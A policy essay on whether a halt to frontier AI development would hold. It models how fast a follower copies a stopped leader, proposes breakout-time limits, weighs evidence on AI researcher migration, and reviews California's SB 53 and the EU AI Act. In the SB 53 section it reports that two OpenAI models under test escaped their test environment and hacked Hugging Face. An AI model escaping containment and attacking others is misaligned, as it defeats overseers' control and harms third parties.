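While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks, and so does the amount left to copy. The follower slows down as it approaches. If a and δ stay constant, it draws level after:

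catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. His follower begins 0.0585 behind the leader. Its own research adds 0.00162 a month, and diffusion closes 10.63 per cent of the gap each month (δ = 0.1063). When the leader stops, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month, nearly four times as much as the follower's own research. The logarithm is 1.58, and dividing it by δ gives about 15 months for the follower to catch up. Without diffusion, its own research would take 36 months to close the gap.

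The follower covers the first half of the gap in less than five months and needs ten for the second half.

In Gan's full version, compute keeps growing and better models speed up research, which cuts the catch-up time to 12 months. The follower starts six months behind, so the leader can stop for twice the length of its lead before losing it. But a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is less than its initial lag.

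The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, not a finding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12. Gan chose a and δ so that his model would reproduce a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The model then implies that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, but Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this share. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. Citing the 81 per cent as evidence that China mostly copies would be circular, because the figure follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time.

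Gan also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, but Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If compute grew more slowly and a and δ stayed the same, the follower would take longer than 12 months.

The model also has only one follower, which is close behind the leader. A country such as India or Britain would start further behind and do less research of its own. The table shows the simple formula's results for weaker followers. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower with a tenth of the speed has a hundredth of the compute.

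| Follower | Catch-up time with diffusion | Without diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 15 months | 3 years |
| Twice as far behind | 20 months | 6 years |
| Same gap, a tenth of the research speed | 35 months | 30 years |
| Four times as far behind, a tenth of the research speed | 47 months | 120 years |

The middle column is almost certainly too optimistic for countries with few chips. Under the formula, a follower absorbs a tenth of any gap every month, whatever its resources, so a country that did no research could stay about nine months behind a leader moving at a steady speed. In one sense that is true, because such a country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today, but it could not have built the model and would not be able to improve it much. The right-hand column is a better guide to how fast a weak follower would progress once it had nobody to learn from, although growing compute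 and AI research assistants would shorten all of these times.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. When the two are equally capable, that research moves at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader could therefore cut the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 50 per cent to 0.86 per cent and stay ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5 per cent, the follower could pass it after about 20 months. A leader could slow down to 0.86 per cent safely only if the follower's own research is as slow as it is in the model. The lead would also shrink while the leader moved slowly, which would leave less time to stop completely later.

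### Would an American slowdown slow everyone?

*America First* points to a tension in what American companies and officials say about China. They warn that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down, but some also say that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models. If copying matters as much as they claim, a slowdown in the United States might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have talented teams and techniques of their own.

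The MIRI team takes the opposite view, that the second-place country would catch up with a leader that stopped and then keep going. Gan's calibrated example supports the claim about catching up, since the follower passes a leader that stops for more than 12 months.

Both views could be partly right, because copying can take a follower up to the halted leader but not beyond. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace with the leader before the halt and that speeds are constant. If diffusion supplied 58 per cent of its progress, it would catch up in one and a half times its lag and then continue at 42 per cent of its former speed. If diffusion supplied 94 per cent, it would catch up in three times its lag and then continue at 6 per cent. With a three-month lag, catching up would take four and a half months in the first case and nine in the second. With a lag of six and a half months, it would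 take about ten months and twenty months respectively.

So China would probably catch up within two years in either case. The two views differ much more about what happens afterwards. Progress that took a year at the old speed would take the more independent follower about two and a half years and the more dependent one nearly seventeen. Both figures are too long because they leave out growing compute and help from AI, but the difference between them matters for American policy. A halt would be hard to defend in Washington if China could continue at almost half the old speed. If China could advance only very slowly past the old frontier, American developers would have plenty of time to restart.

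Chip data suggest that China depends less on the leader than Gan's follower does. His follower does research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which by his square-root rule would take less than 2 per cent of the leader's research compute. Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, so China has roughly 14 per cent as much as the United States. By the same rule, China's own research would run at about 37 per cent of the American speed. With that figure in the simple formula, and G and δ unchanged, the catch-up time falls from 15 months to 8. This check is rough because it relies on national totals, but it counts against the hope that a US slowdown alone would be nearly as effective as a global one.

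The effect of a halt also depends on who stops. If only Anthropic halted, followers could still copy OpenAI's models. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that when one laboratory restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly, so risk falls much less than under a common rule.

*America First* also raises the possibility that American companies would slow only their public releases and continue their research in private. Followers would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. This kind of slowdown would appeal less to people who want one because they fear what companies build internally.

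To help settle the matter, the essay calls for an estimate of the share of each non-American model that derives from the public capabilities of American ones. A developer could estimate this by training the same base model with and without outputs from American models and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this properly because they don't have the training data, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish the answer, unless perhaps the share is very small.

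Lags after a cut in access are easier to observe. If followers depend heavily on distillation and the defences work, their lag should keep growing for a year or more. So far the evidence suggests it is shrinking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But these are only two releases from one company, and nobody outside knows how well the defences worked.

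Another useful measure would be the number of tasks on which a follower gets a result before any public American model does, as K3 did by taking first place in coding. If such cases became common and held up on private tests, they would show that followers can advance without a leader to imitate.

### Setting a pause by breakout time

A pause on AI development needs a limit on what developers may build. A September 2026 proposal bases its limit on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. Breakout time for AI is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one, such as a model that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Governments would permit only models that leave a breakout time of at least two to three years.

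The target is long because the estimate could easily be wrong. If governments aim for three years and the true figure is one year, they still have time to notice a violation and respond. If they aim for one year and are wrong by the same factor, they have four months.

The main difficulty is that each AI model helps to build the next, whereas enriching half the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich. A strong model can write code, run experiments and improve training methods, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may take less time than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore still leave too little breakout time.

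The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, which is already less than its target. It would therefore require developers to return to older models by destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Tighter limits on chips could replace some of this. A pause that permitted GPT-6 but allowed each owner half as many chips might leave as much time as one that permitted only the older Fable 5.

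Destroying weights works only while no equivalent model is available to download, which was true for less than two months. According to Willison, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just after the model scored slightly higher than both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Similar test scores don't guarantee that K3.1 Pro is as useful for AI research. But anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can now start from roughly the level that the proposal was meant to remove, and no government can recall those copies.

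Breakout time also shrinks during a pause if chip production continues. In Gan's example, both countries halt, and a follower that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two, even though the capability gap has not changed. He measures the time to match a rival, while the September proposal measures the time to reach dangerous capabilities, but extra compute shortens both. To address this, the proposal would let the authority in charge lower the limits as circumstances change. Each strong open-weight release makes lowering the permitted capability less effective, so the authority would increasingly have to rely on limiting how many chips anyone can hold.

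## What makes AI researchers change country

Belrose's prediction of a brain drain assumes that many researchers are willing to move and that a rule on their work would make them do so. The evidence on the first assumption is fairly good. The closest evidence on the second comes from visas, taxes and research funding, which affect people's lives differently from a safety rule.

### Where top researchers train and work

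Analysts often identify top AI researchers by looking at who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 59 per cent worked at American institutions, 11 per cent at Chinese ones and 10 per cent in Europe. Most of those working in the United States had come from elsewhere. Only 31 per cent had taken their first degree there, while 27 per cent had taken it in China and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. (Researchers in this field use the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality.)

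At the 2022 conference, the American share had fallen to 42 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 per cent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that by 2025, nine of the ten universities where the most authors had studied as undergraduates were Chinese. These figures probably understate the American position at the frontier, because the leading American companies now publish little. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of AI graduates was growing faster in China, but the United States still led in top researchers and laboratories.

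China's rise owes more to researchers who stayed in China than to those who returned. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries. That is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year, over a period that included visa delays, espionage investigations, a pandemic and the growth of a strong Chinese AI industry. That so few left under these conditions suggests top researchers are less likely to move than the displacement claim implies.

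Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu later left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. These examples give some support to the MIRI team's worry that even a handful of departures could help a foreign programme a great deal.

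But China now has plenty of researchers who never left. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of people who had written papers for DeepSeek, and found that 53.5 per cent of the 271 whose employers it could identify had worked only at Chinese institutions. A company like DeepSeek would benefit from a few more researchers from California, but it could manage without them. A middle power with few experienced teams would gain more from the same people, if it had chips for them to use.

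### The reported fall of 89 per cent

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Next Web (2026) misreported the 80 per cent figure as the share of the total decline that happened in the last year.

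The headline is also misleading because the 89 per cent probably refers to net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, rather than arrivals alone. The chapter measures mobility as net flow, and the Stanford HAI website illustrates the figure with a chart of net flows. Net flow can fall sharply when arrivals fall modestly. If 1,000 people arrive and 800 leave, the net gain is 200. If arrivals then fall by 18 per cent, to 820, and departures stay at 800, the net gain is 20, a fall of 90 per cent.

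The net flow of AI researchers into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 2025 figure is 89 per cent below the 2017 level and 80 per cent below the 2024 level, net flow was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. On these figures, roughly half of the drop between 2017 and 2025 came after 2024.

The numbers look small because they are monthly averages over 12 months. Every country's figure for 2025 is a whole number of twelfths, as an average of monthly head counts would be. The United States therefore gained about 312 people in all of 2025, compared with nearly 3,900 in the peak year. It already had about 220,500 of the people in the dataset, more than four times as many as India, which came second.

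The dataset has a serious gap for any argument about China. According to the appendix published by Stanford HAI (2026), the data company Zeki identified 658,000 people outside China who had contributed to AI research, datasets or models, and followed their careers in 21 countries. Those countries' net flows in 2025 add up to only four people, which suggests that the count includes only moves among the 21 and would miss a move from Seattle to Shanghai.

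Data for the most recent year are the least reliable because people are slow to update their online profiles. Zeki assumes they remain in their last known country until a new one appears. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) finds that inflows and outflows have been falling, and concludes that AI talent is increasingly staying put. That may well be true, but late updates would produce the same pattern.

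The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also uses online profiles but defines AI talent much more loosely, as anyone with a degree and at least one listed skill in a field such as data science or neural networks. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) counts 315,000 such people moving between countries in 2025, 12 per cent fewer than in 2024. BCG's earlier *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) estimated that the United States gained a net 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, about 7 per cent of the country's total.

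| Source | People counted | Period | American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors outside China | 2025 | Net gain of about 312, down from nearly 3,900 at the 2022 peak |
| BCG | Foreign AI workers | Three years to 2025 | Net gain of 32,000 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 NeurIPS authors of Chinese origin in the United States | 2019 to 2025 | 13 left |

The three counts are too different to combine. None of them shows researchers leaving the United States in large numbers, although the first count would miss any who went to China. They are consistent with the country keeping most of its researchers but becoming worse at attracting new ones.

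### What researchers say would make them move

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, surveyed researchers about moving to another country in September and October 2019. It emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17 per cent) completed the survey. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a random sample of 446 who had not replied. The two groups were similar, though respondents were slightly more likely to be academics and had slightly weaker publication records. The comparison can't show whether people who wanted to move were more likely to answer. Most respondents worked only in universities, so the survey may also be a poor guide to the staff of frontier companies.

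Survey respondents named the countries they had a greater than 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years. Among those not already living in each country, 58 per cent chose the United States, 35 per cent the United Kingdom, 28 per cent Canada, 25 per cent Switzerland and 16 per cent France. Only 10 per cent chose China, and most of them seem to have been Chinese. The answers from people already in the United States matter more for the claim that national rules push researchers abroad. Thirty-seven per cent of them said they were unlikely to move anywhere, a higher share than in any other country where many respondents lived.

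If each of the remaining 63 per cent had a one-in-four chance of leaving within three years, about 16 per cent of researchers in the United States would have left by then. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 13 per cent of their Chinese-origin group had left after six years. The two groups differ, the pandemic closed borders soon after the survey, and the later count would miss anyone who left and came back. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers overestimate how likely they are to move, as most people probably do when a survey asks them about living abroad.

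Respondents also said which factors were important when they considered a move, and could choose as many as they liked.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Family, friends and other personal relations there | 60% |
| Ease of immigration or incentives to move | 47% |
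| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

Regulation of AI research was not on the list. It was also missing from a separate question about serious problems for AI research in the respondent's country, which offered choices such as a lack of funding, visa problems and an unhelpful political climate. Both questions had a box for other answers, but people rarely think of options they aren't shown. The survey therefore can't show whether researchers care about regulation. There was also very little AI regulation in 2019.

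The options closest to AI rules are easy to misread. "Political climate" could include those rules, but it could also mean war, racism or the government of the day. "Professional opportunities", which almost everyone called important, probably matters more. A rule that made companies publish safety plans would hardly affect a researcher's opportunities, while a ban on training large models could remove the job altogether.

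Later surveys found similar reasons for moving. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Among those who had left the country, 58 per cent said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to their decision, and 57 per cent said the same of family and friends. The American immigration system came third, at 33 per cent. This is better evidence than the GovAI answers in one respect, because these people had actually moved.

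Visa problems can also force researchers to leave a country when they would prefer to stay. In the same 2020 survey, 60 per cent of non-citizens living in the United States reported significant problems with its immigration system, while 12 per cent of non-citizens living elsewhere reported such problems in the country where they lived. A safety rule would not end anyone's right to live in a country unless they lost a job that their visa depended on.

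### How inventors and companies have responded to policy

Surveys record what people say about hypothetical moves. Economists have also studied what scientists and companies did after a policy changed, and tried to separate the policy's effect from other causes.

Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records from 1977 onwards to study how top inventors responded to changes in top tax rates. Their main difficulty was separating the effect of taxes from that of other things countries change at the same time, such as research funding. They therefore compared the very best inventors, who usually earn enough to pay the top rate, with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year, who are less likely to earn that much.

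They report elasticities, the percentage change in the number of inventors in a country when the share of income those inventors keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity was about 0.03 for top inventors living in their own country and about 1 for foreign ones.

Suppose a country raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent. Top earners then keep 54 per cent of each extra dollar instead of 60, a tenth less. A country with 1,000 top inventors of its own and 200 foreign ones would lose about 3 of its own and about 20 of the foreign ones. The 20 would include people who chose not to come as well as people who left.

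American AI research depends heavily on foreigners, so it could be more exposed than this example suggests. Of every 1,000 NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019, about 310 had taken their first degree in the United States and 690 elsewhere. If they responded to the same tax rise as the inventors did, the country would lose about one person from the first group and 69 from the second. The second figure is probably too high, since many of the 690 have lived in the United States for years and may now behave more like natives.

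The tax study also found that inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes, presumably because they could transfer to another office without changing employer. Inventors responded less if their company did more of its research in the country where they lived. Both findings apply to frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind could move people between California and London quite easily, but most American developers do so much of their research at home that a researcher who left would also leave behind colleagues and chips.

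In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023), the economist Britta Glennon studied how companies respond to limits on visas for skilled workers. The United States limits the number of new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and demand usually exceeds the limit. Glennon compared companies that depended heavily on these visas with companies that didn't, before and after the limit tightened. The companies that lost access hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. On average, they added about 0.4 foreign jobs for every visa they failed to get, and the most international companies added nearly one.

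If the government refused 1,000 visas to typical multinationals, about 400 jobs would appear at their offices abroad. This estimate is the best evidence that a national restriction can push skilled work into other countries, and it shows that the work can move even when no resident emigrates. But a visa limit is unusually easy to get round, because a company with foreign offices can still employ the same person on the same project abroad. A small company without foreign offices can't do this.

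A restriction can also deter people it doesn't formally cover. Glennon, Robert Flynn and two colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after relations between the two countries worsened. Policy changes alone could not explain the drop, which they attribute to perceived hostility. The most talented students, who had the most alternatives, accounted for most of it, and many of them went to other English-speaking countries. The number of people lost can therefore understate the loss of talent. The political mood around an AI law could also affect recruitment even if the law placed few requirements on researchers.

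### American science in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has given researchers new reasons to leave the United States or stay away from it. In 2025 it cut research funding, and that September it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The number of new international students at American universities fell 17 per cent that autumn.

In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75 per cent said they were considering leaving, according to the Japanese research institute RIETI. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll probably attracted the most worried ones, and considering a move is a much weaker commitment than planning one. Applications from researchers in the United States for the European Research Council's early-career grants have nearly tripled in recent years. Applying takes more effort than answering a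 poll, but most applicants don't win a grant, and those who do can still decide not to go.

Recorded moves look very different. BCG (2026) finds that 19 per cent fewer people with doctorates moved between countries in 2025 than in 2024, while the share moving to the United States rose by 1.2 percentage points. The number arriving there must still have fallen, because the gain in share was too small to offset the drop in the total. The United States did a little worse in AI. BCG writes in its article that the country "ceded ground", but in its slides only that it didn't widen its lead.

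These figures can't show how many scientists the new policies drove out. They end in December 2025, only three months after the visa fee, and researchers take longer than that to move a family and a laboratory, or to update their profiles. Cuts in other countries may also have reduced the number of jobs that Americans could move to. Still, the figures to the end of 2025 show nothing close to the exodus that the *Nature* poll suggested.

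In BCG's data, France and Spain gained in every category, Germany rose to third place for people with doctorates, and the United Arab Emirates was catching up with Britain in AI. Canada and Britain, which AI researchers in the GovAI survey had liked best after the United States, lost ground. Stanford HAI's narrower count gives Britain a net gain of about 62 people in 2025, the largest after the American one, and Canada a net loss of about 85. The two sources disagree about Britain, possibly because BCG looks at arrivals and Stanford HAI subtracts departures.

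BCG ranks India among the top three destinations for AI talent, and thinks most of the arrivals are Indians returning from countries such as the United States and Britain. But in Stanford HAI's count, India lost about 203 more people than it gained, the largest net loss of any country covered. More Indian researchers may be returning, or fewer may be leaving, and either would reduce the supply to American laboratories.

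BCG predicted in July 2025 that the new policies would have little effect on the existing AI workforce in the near future but could significantly affect the next generation of top researchers. The figures so far fit that prediction. A student who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 would not have finished it until about 2031, so a restriction lasting a year or two would end before it reduced the number of researchers available to laboratories.

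### Applying this to safety rules

People who are settled in a country rarely leave it because of a policy, and this is the finding that applies best to AI. It holds for inventors' responses to taxes, for Chinese researchers during years of political tension, and so far for American scientists after the cuts. There is no obvious reason a rule requiring safety tests, audits or incident reports would have a larger effect, since it would fall mainly on the employer and change the researcher's pay, visa and daily work very little. A country that adopted such a rule should expect few departures, and perhaps somewhat fewer arrivals if foreigners took it as a sign that AI research was unwelcome.

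The visa study is less encouraging, because companies can respond without anyone emigrating. If a safety rule applied only to work done within the country, a company with offices in several countries might run the restricted project in another one. The figure of 0.4 jobs per visa can't be used to predict how often this would happen, because visas restrict where people work, and hiring abroad costs a company relatively little. Moving a frontier project would also require chips, electricity and a whole team in the new location. A rule that also covered the company's work abroad would prevent such moves.

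None of this evidence covers a change as drastic as a halt to frontier training, which would take away researchers' work, whereas the tax changes took away only part of a high income. Some researchers would move to safety research or to building products with existing models, but others would find their speciality legal only in another country. The elasticity of 0.03 for people in their own country is very weak evidence of how that second group would behave.

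The countries those researchers like lack frontier developers of their own. If the United States alone halted, China would be the only country left with frontier companies. In the GovAI survey, 53 per cent of respondents with a Chinese first degree put their chance of moving to China above one in four, against about 5 per cent of everyone else. If American institutions still had their 2019 make-up, these rates would put about 18 per cent of their top researchers above that threshold, mostly people who had studied in China. An American halt would raise that share by making American jobs worse, but a Chinese halt at the same time would remove the main reason to go.

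None of these studies tests Belrose's most distinctive prediction, that the least cautious researchers would be the ones to leave. The GovAI questions about moving didn't cover views on AI risk, and patent records don't include them. The study of Chinese students does show that people who respond to a policy can differ from those who don't, since the most talented were the most likely to go elsewhere. Caution could matter in a similar way, because a researcher who thinks a halt is sensible has little reason to escape it. Those who left would probably be less worried about the risks than those who stayed, even if most people decided mainly on the basis of jobs and family.

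## What happened when one jurisdiction tightened its rules

No country has yet banned frontier training, so the strongest form of the displacement claim is untested and the available evidence is indirect. California and the European Union have passed milder AI laws, and in both cases companies warned beforehand that people or firms would leave. Governments have also put much tighter limits on other work that scientists and companies badly wanted to do. Useful records exist for three of those cases: American limits on funding for stem cell research, the 1970s safety rules on gene splicing, and China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

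### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. Critics objected to new liability for harm caused by AI and to identity checks on cloud computing customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

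In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not estimate how many would go. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill's perjury penalties "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

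These warnings were about leaving a state, which is much easier than leaving a country. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to Texas needs no visa and may keep the same employer. Such a move also does not help foreign competitors. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, which would have applied in Texas too. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered.

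Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the competing predictions about it were never tested. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Moses points out that California still sets no safety standard that a frontier model has to meet before release.

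Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there is no public record of a developer or research team leaving California because of it. OpenAI has even asked for a stricter version. In July 2026, two models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the hack, although SB 53 did not require it to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had once opposed the law, now wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) confirms the request. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible that month, and it wanted the law to cover only a narrow set of incidents. Still, it would be unlikely to ask for broader disclosure rules if the existing ones were driving its engineers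 away. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener thinks the narrower law was a mistake.

Some rich Californians did leave, or moved their companies, but over a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, moved a number of their companies to Nevada and Florida, and the investor Peter Thiel moved Thiel Capital to Miami. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, the founders' relocated companies include those that manage their yachts and their stakes in a private airport terminal. Such companies can move with little more than paperwork, and their departure doesn't indicate where Google does its AI research.

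SB 53 is a weak test of the displacement claim because it is new and requires little of developers or their staff, and because people who leave don't always give their reasons. Alternatives within the United States have also become less attractive, since New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Stricter rules may provide a better test later. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory outside verification, auditors stationed inside companies, and "kill switches" for shutting models down.

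### Threats, surveys and moves in Europe

European companies and OpenAI made similar predictions about the EU's AI Act. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The next month more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens, Renault and Heineken, warned in an open letter that the draft could make innovative companies move abroad and investors withdraw their money. They were trying to change the draft, so they had a strong reason to stress the danger.

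A survey is slightly better evidence than a threat to leave. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the proposed Act, and 16 per cent, or about 18 companies, said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. That figure combines two very different choices, and the companies were responding to a draft that later changed a good deal. There seems to be no follow-up showing how many of the 18 did either.

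The known moves are less dramatic. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. Mistral is still in Paris. It signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, but neither left the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened more European offices. Many of the jobs there are in sales and policy, so the offices are poor evidence of where research happens, but they show that the two companies expected to stay.

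Some companies withheld products from Europe, which was Lofgren's other prediction for California. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most other countries, and in 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models there. Data protection law was the main obstacle in both cases. Withholding a product leaves European customers without it but does not move research abroad.

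Companies also kept lobbying for delays, which usually costs them less than moving. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

Any count of departures also needs a baseline, because European start-ups were moving abroad before the AI Act existed. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that almost 30 per cent of the "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. A French start-up that moves to San Francisco in 2026 might therefore have gone anyway, for American capital and customers. To isolate the Act's effect, a researcher would have to compare AI firms with similar firms that the Act barely affects. There is no sign of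 a wave of departures, but without such a study, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work in laboratories separate from anything the federal government paid for.

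Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the new policy affected American research. They took 16 founding papers in stem cell research and counted the later papers that cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields had begun with American breakthroughs in 1998, but the policy covered only stem cell research. A general decline in American science would have affected both fields equally.

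American stem cell output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level this comparison predicted. The gap was widest in 2003, when output was 40 per cent of the expected level relative to other countries. Output then recovered to between 66 and 74 per cent in 2004 and 2006, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

The top 25 American universities recovered almost to the level expected from the comparison, while other institutions recovered only in part. Furman and his colleagues attribute this to private money, which famous universities could raise more easily. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Working with foreigners also helped, as papers that Americans wrote with co-authors abroad fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

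Some of the early fall is hard to attribute to the policy. Output was already 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and most papers published that year described work done earlier. The study suggests that uncertainty since the 2000 election had put scientists off. If so, a government can lose research before it adopts any rule. The study also measures American output relative to foreign output, so it can't fully separate a decline in American research from growth abroad.

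Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, looked at all 1,847 papers in the field from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Americans accounted for 34 per cent of the authorship, the same as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both find an early lag followed by a recovery. Only 42 papers appeared in the field's first five years, so the lag barely affects the total for the whole period.

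The work did become concentrated in states that paid for it, however, with California alone producing 30 per cent of American papers. Almost 30 per cent of papers by American scientists had a foreign co-author, disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. State money can't explain the start of the recovery, because output had been rising for over a year when the first state grants arrived in December 2005.

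Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse than the United States, which restricted only one source of funding. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Together they produced 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers, less than half their share in two neighbouring fields, other stem cell research (28 per cent) and RNA interference (25 per cent). Part of the shortfall may reflect public attitudes that would have discouraged the research even without a law. But the gap is large and, unlike the American one, does not seem to have closed.

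Far fewer researchers moved than headlines at the time suggested. The best known was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco for Britain in 2001. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) notes that he decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and that he cited political uncertainty.

Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists in 2005 and received 365 usable answers. Among those who ran laboratories, 34 per cent said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, against 21 per cent in less controversial biomedical fields. Many of these moves would have been to other American institutions. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive rules rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, other things being equal. But collaborators mattered more to laboratory heads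 than policy did. When Levine asked them for the most important factor in a move, 37 per cent named the network of collaborators at the new institution and 15 per cent named state funding.

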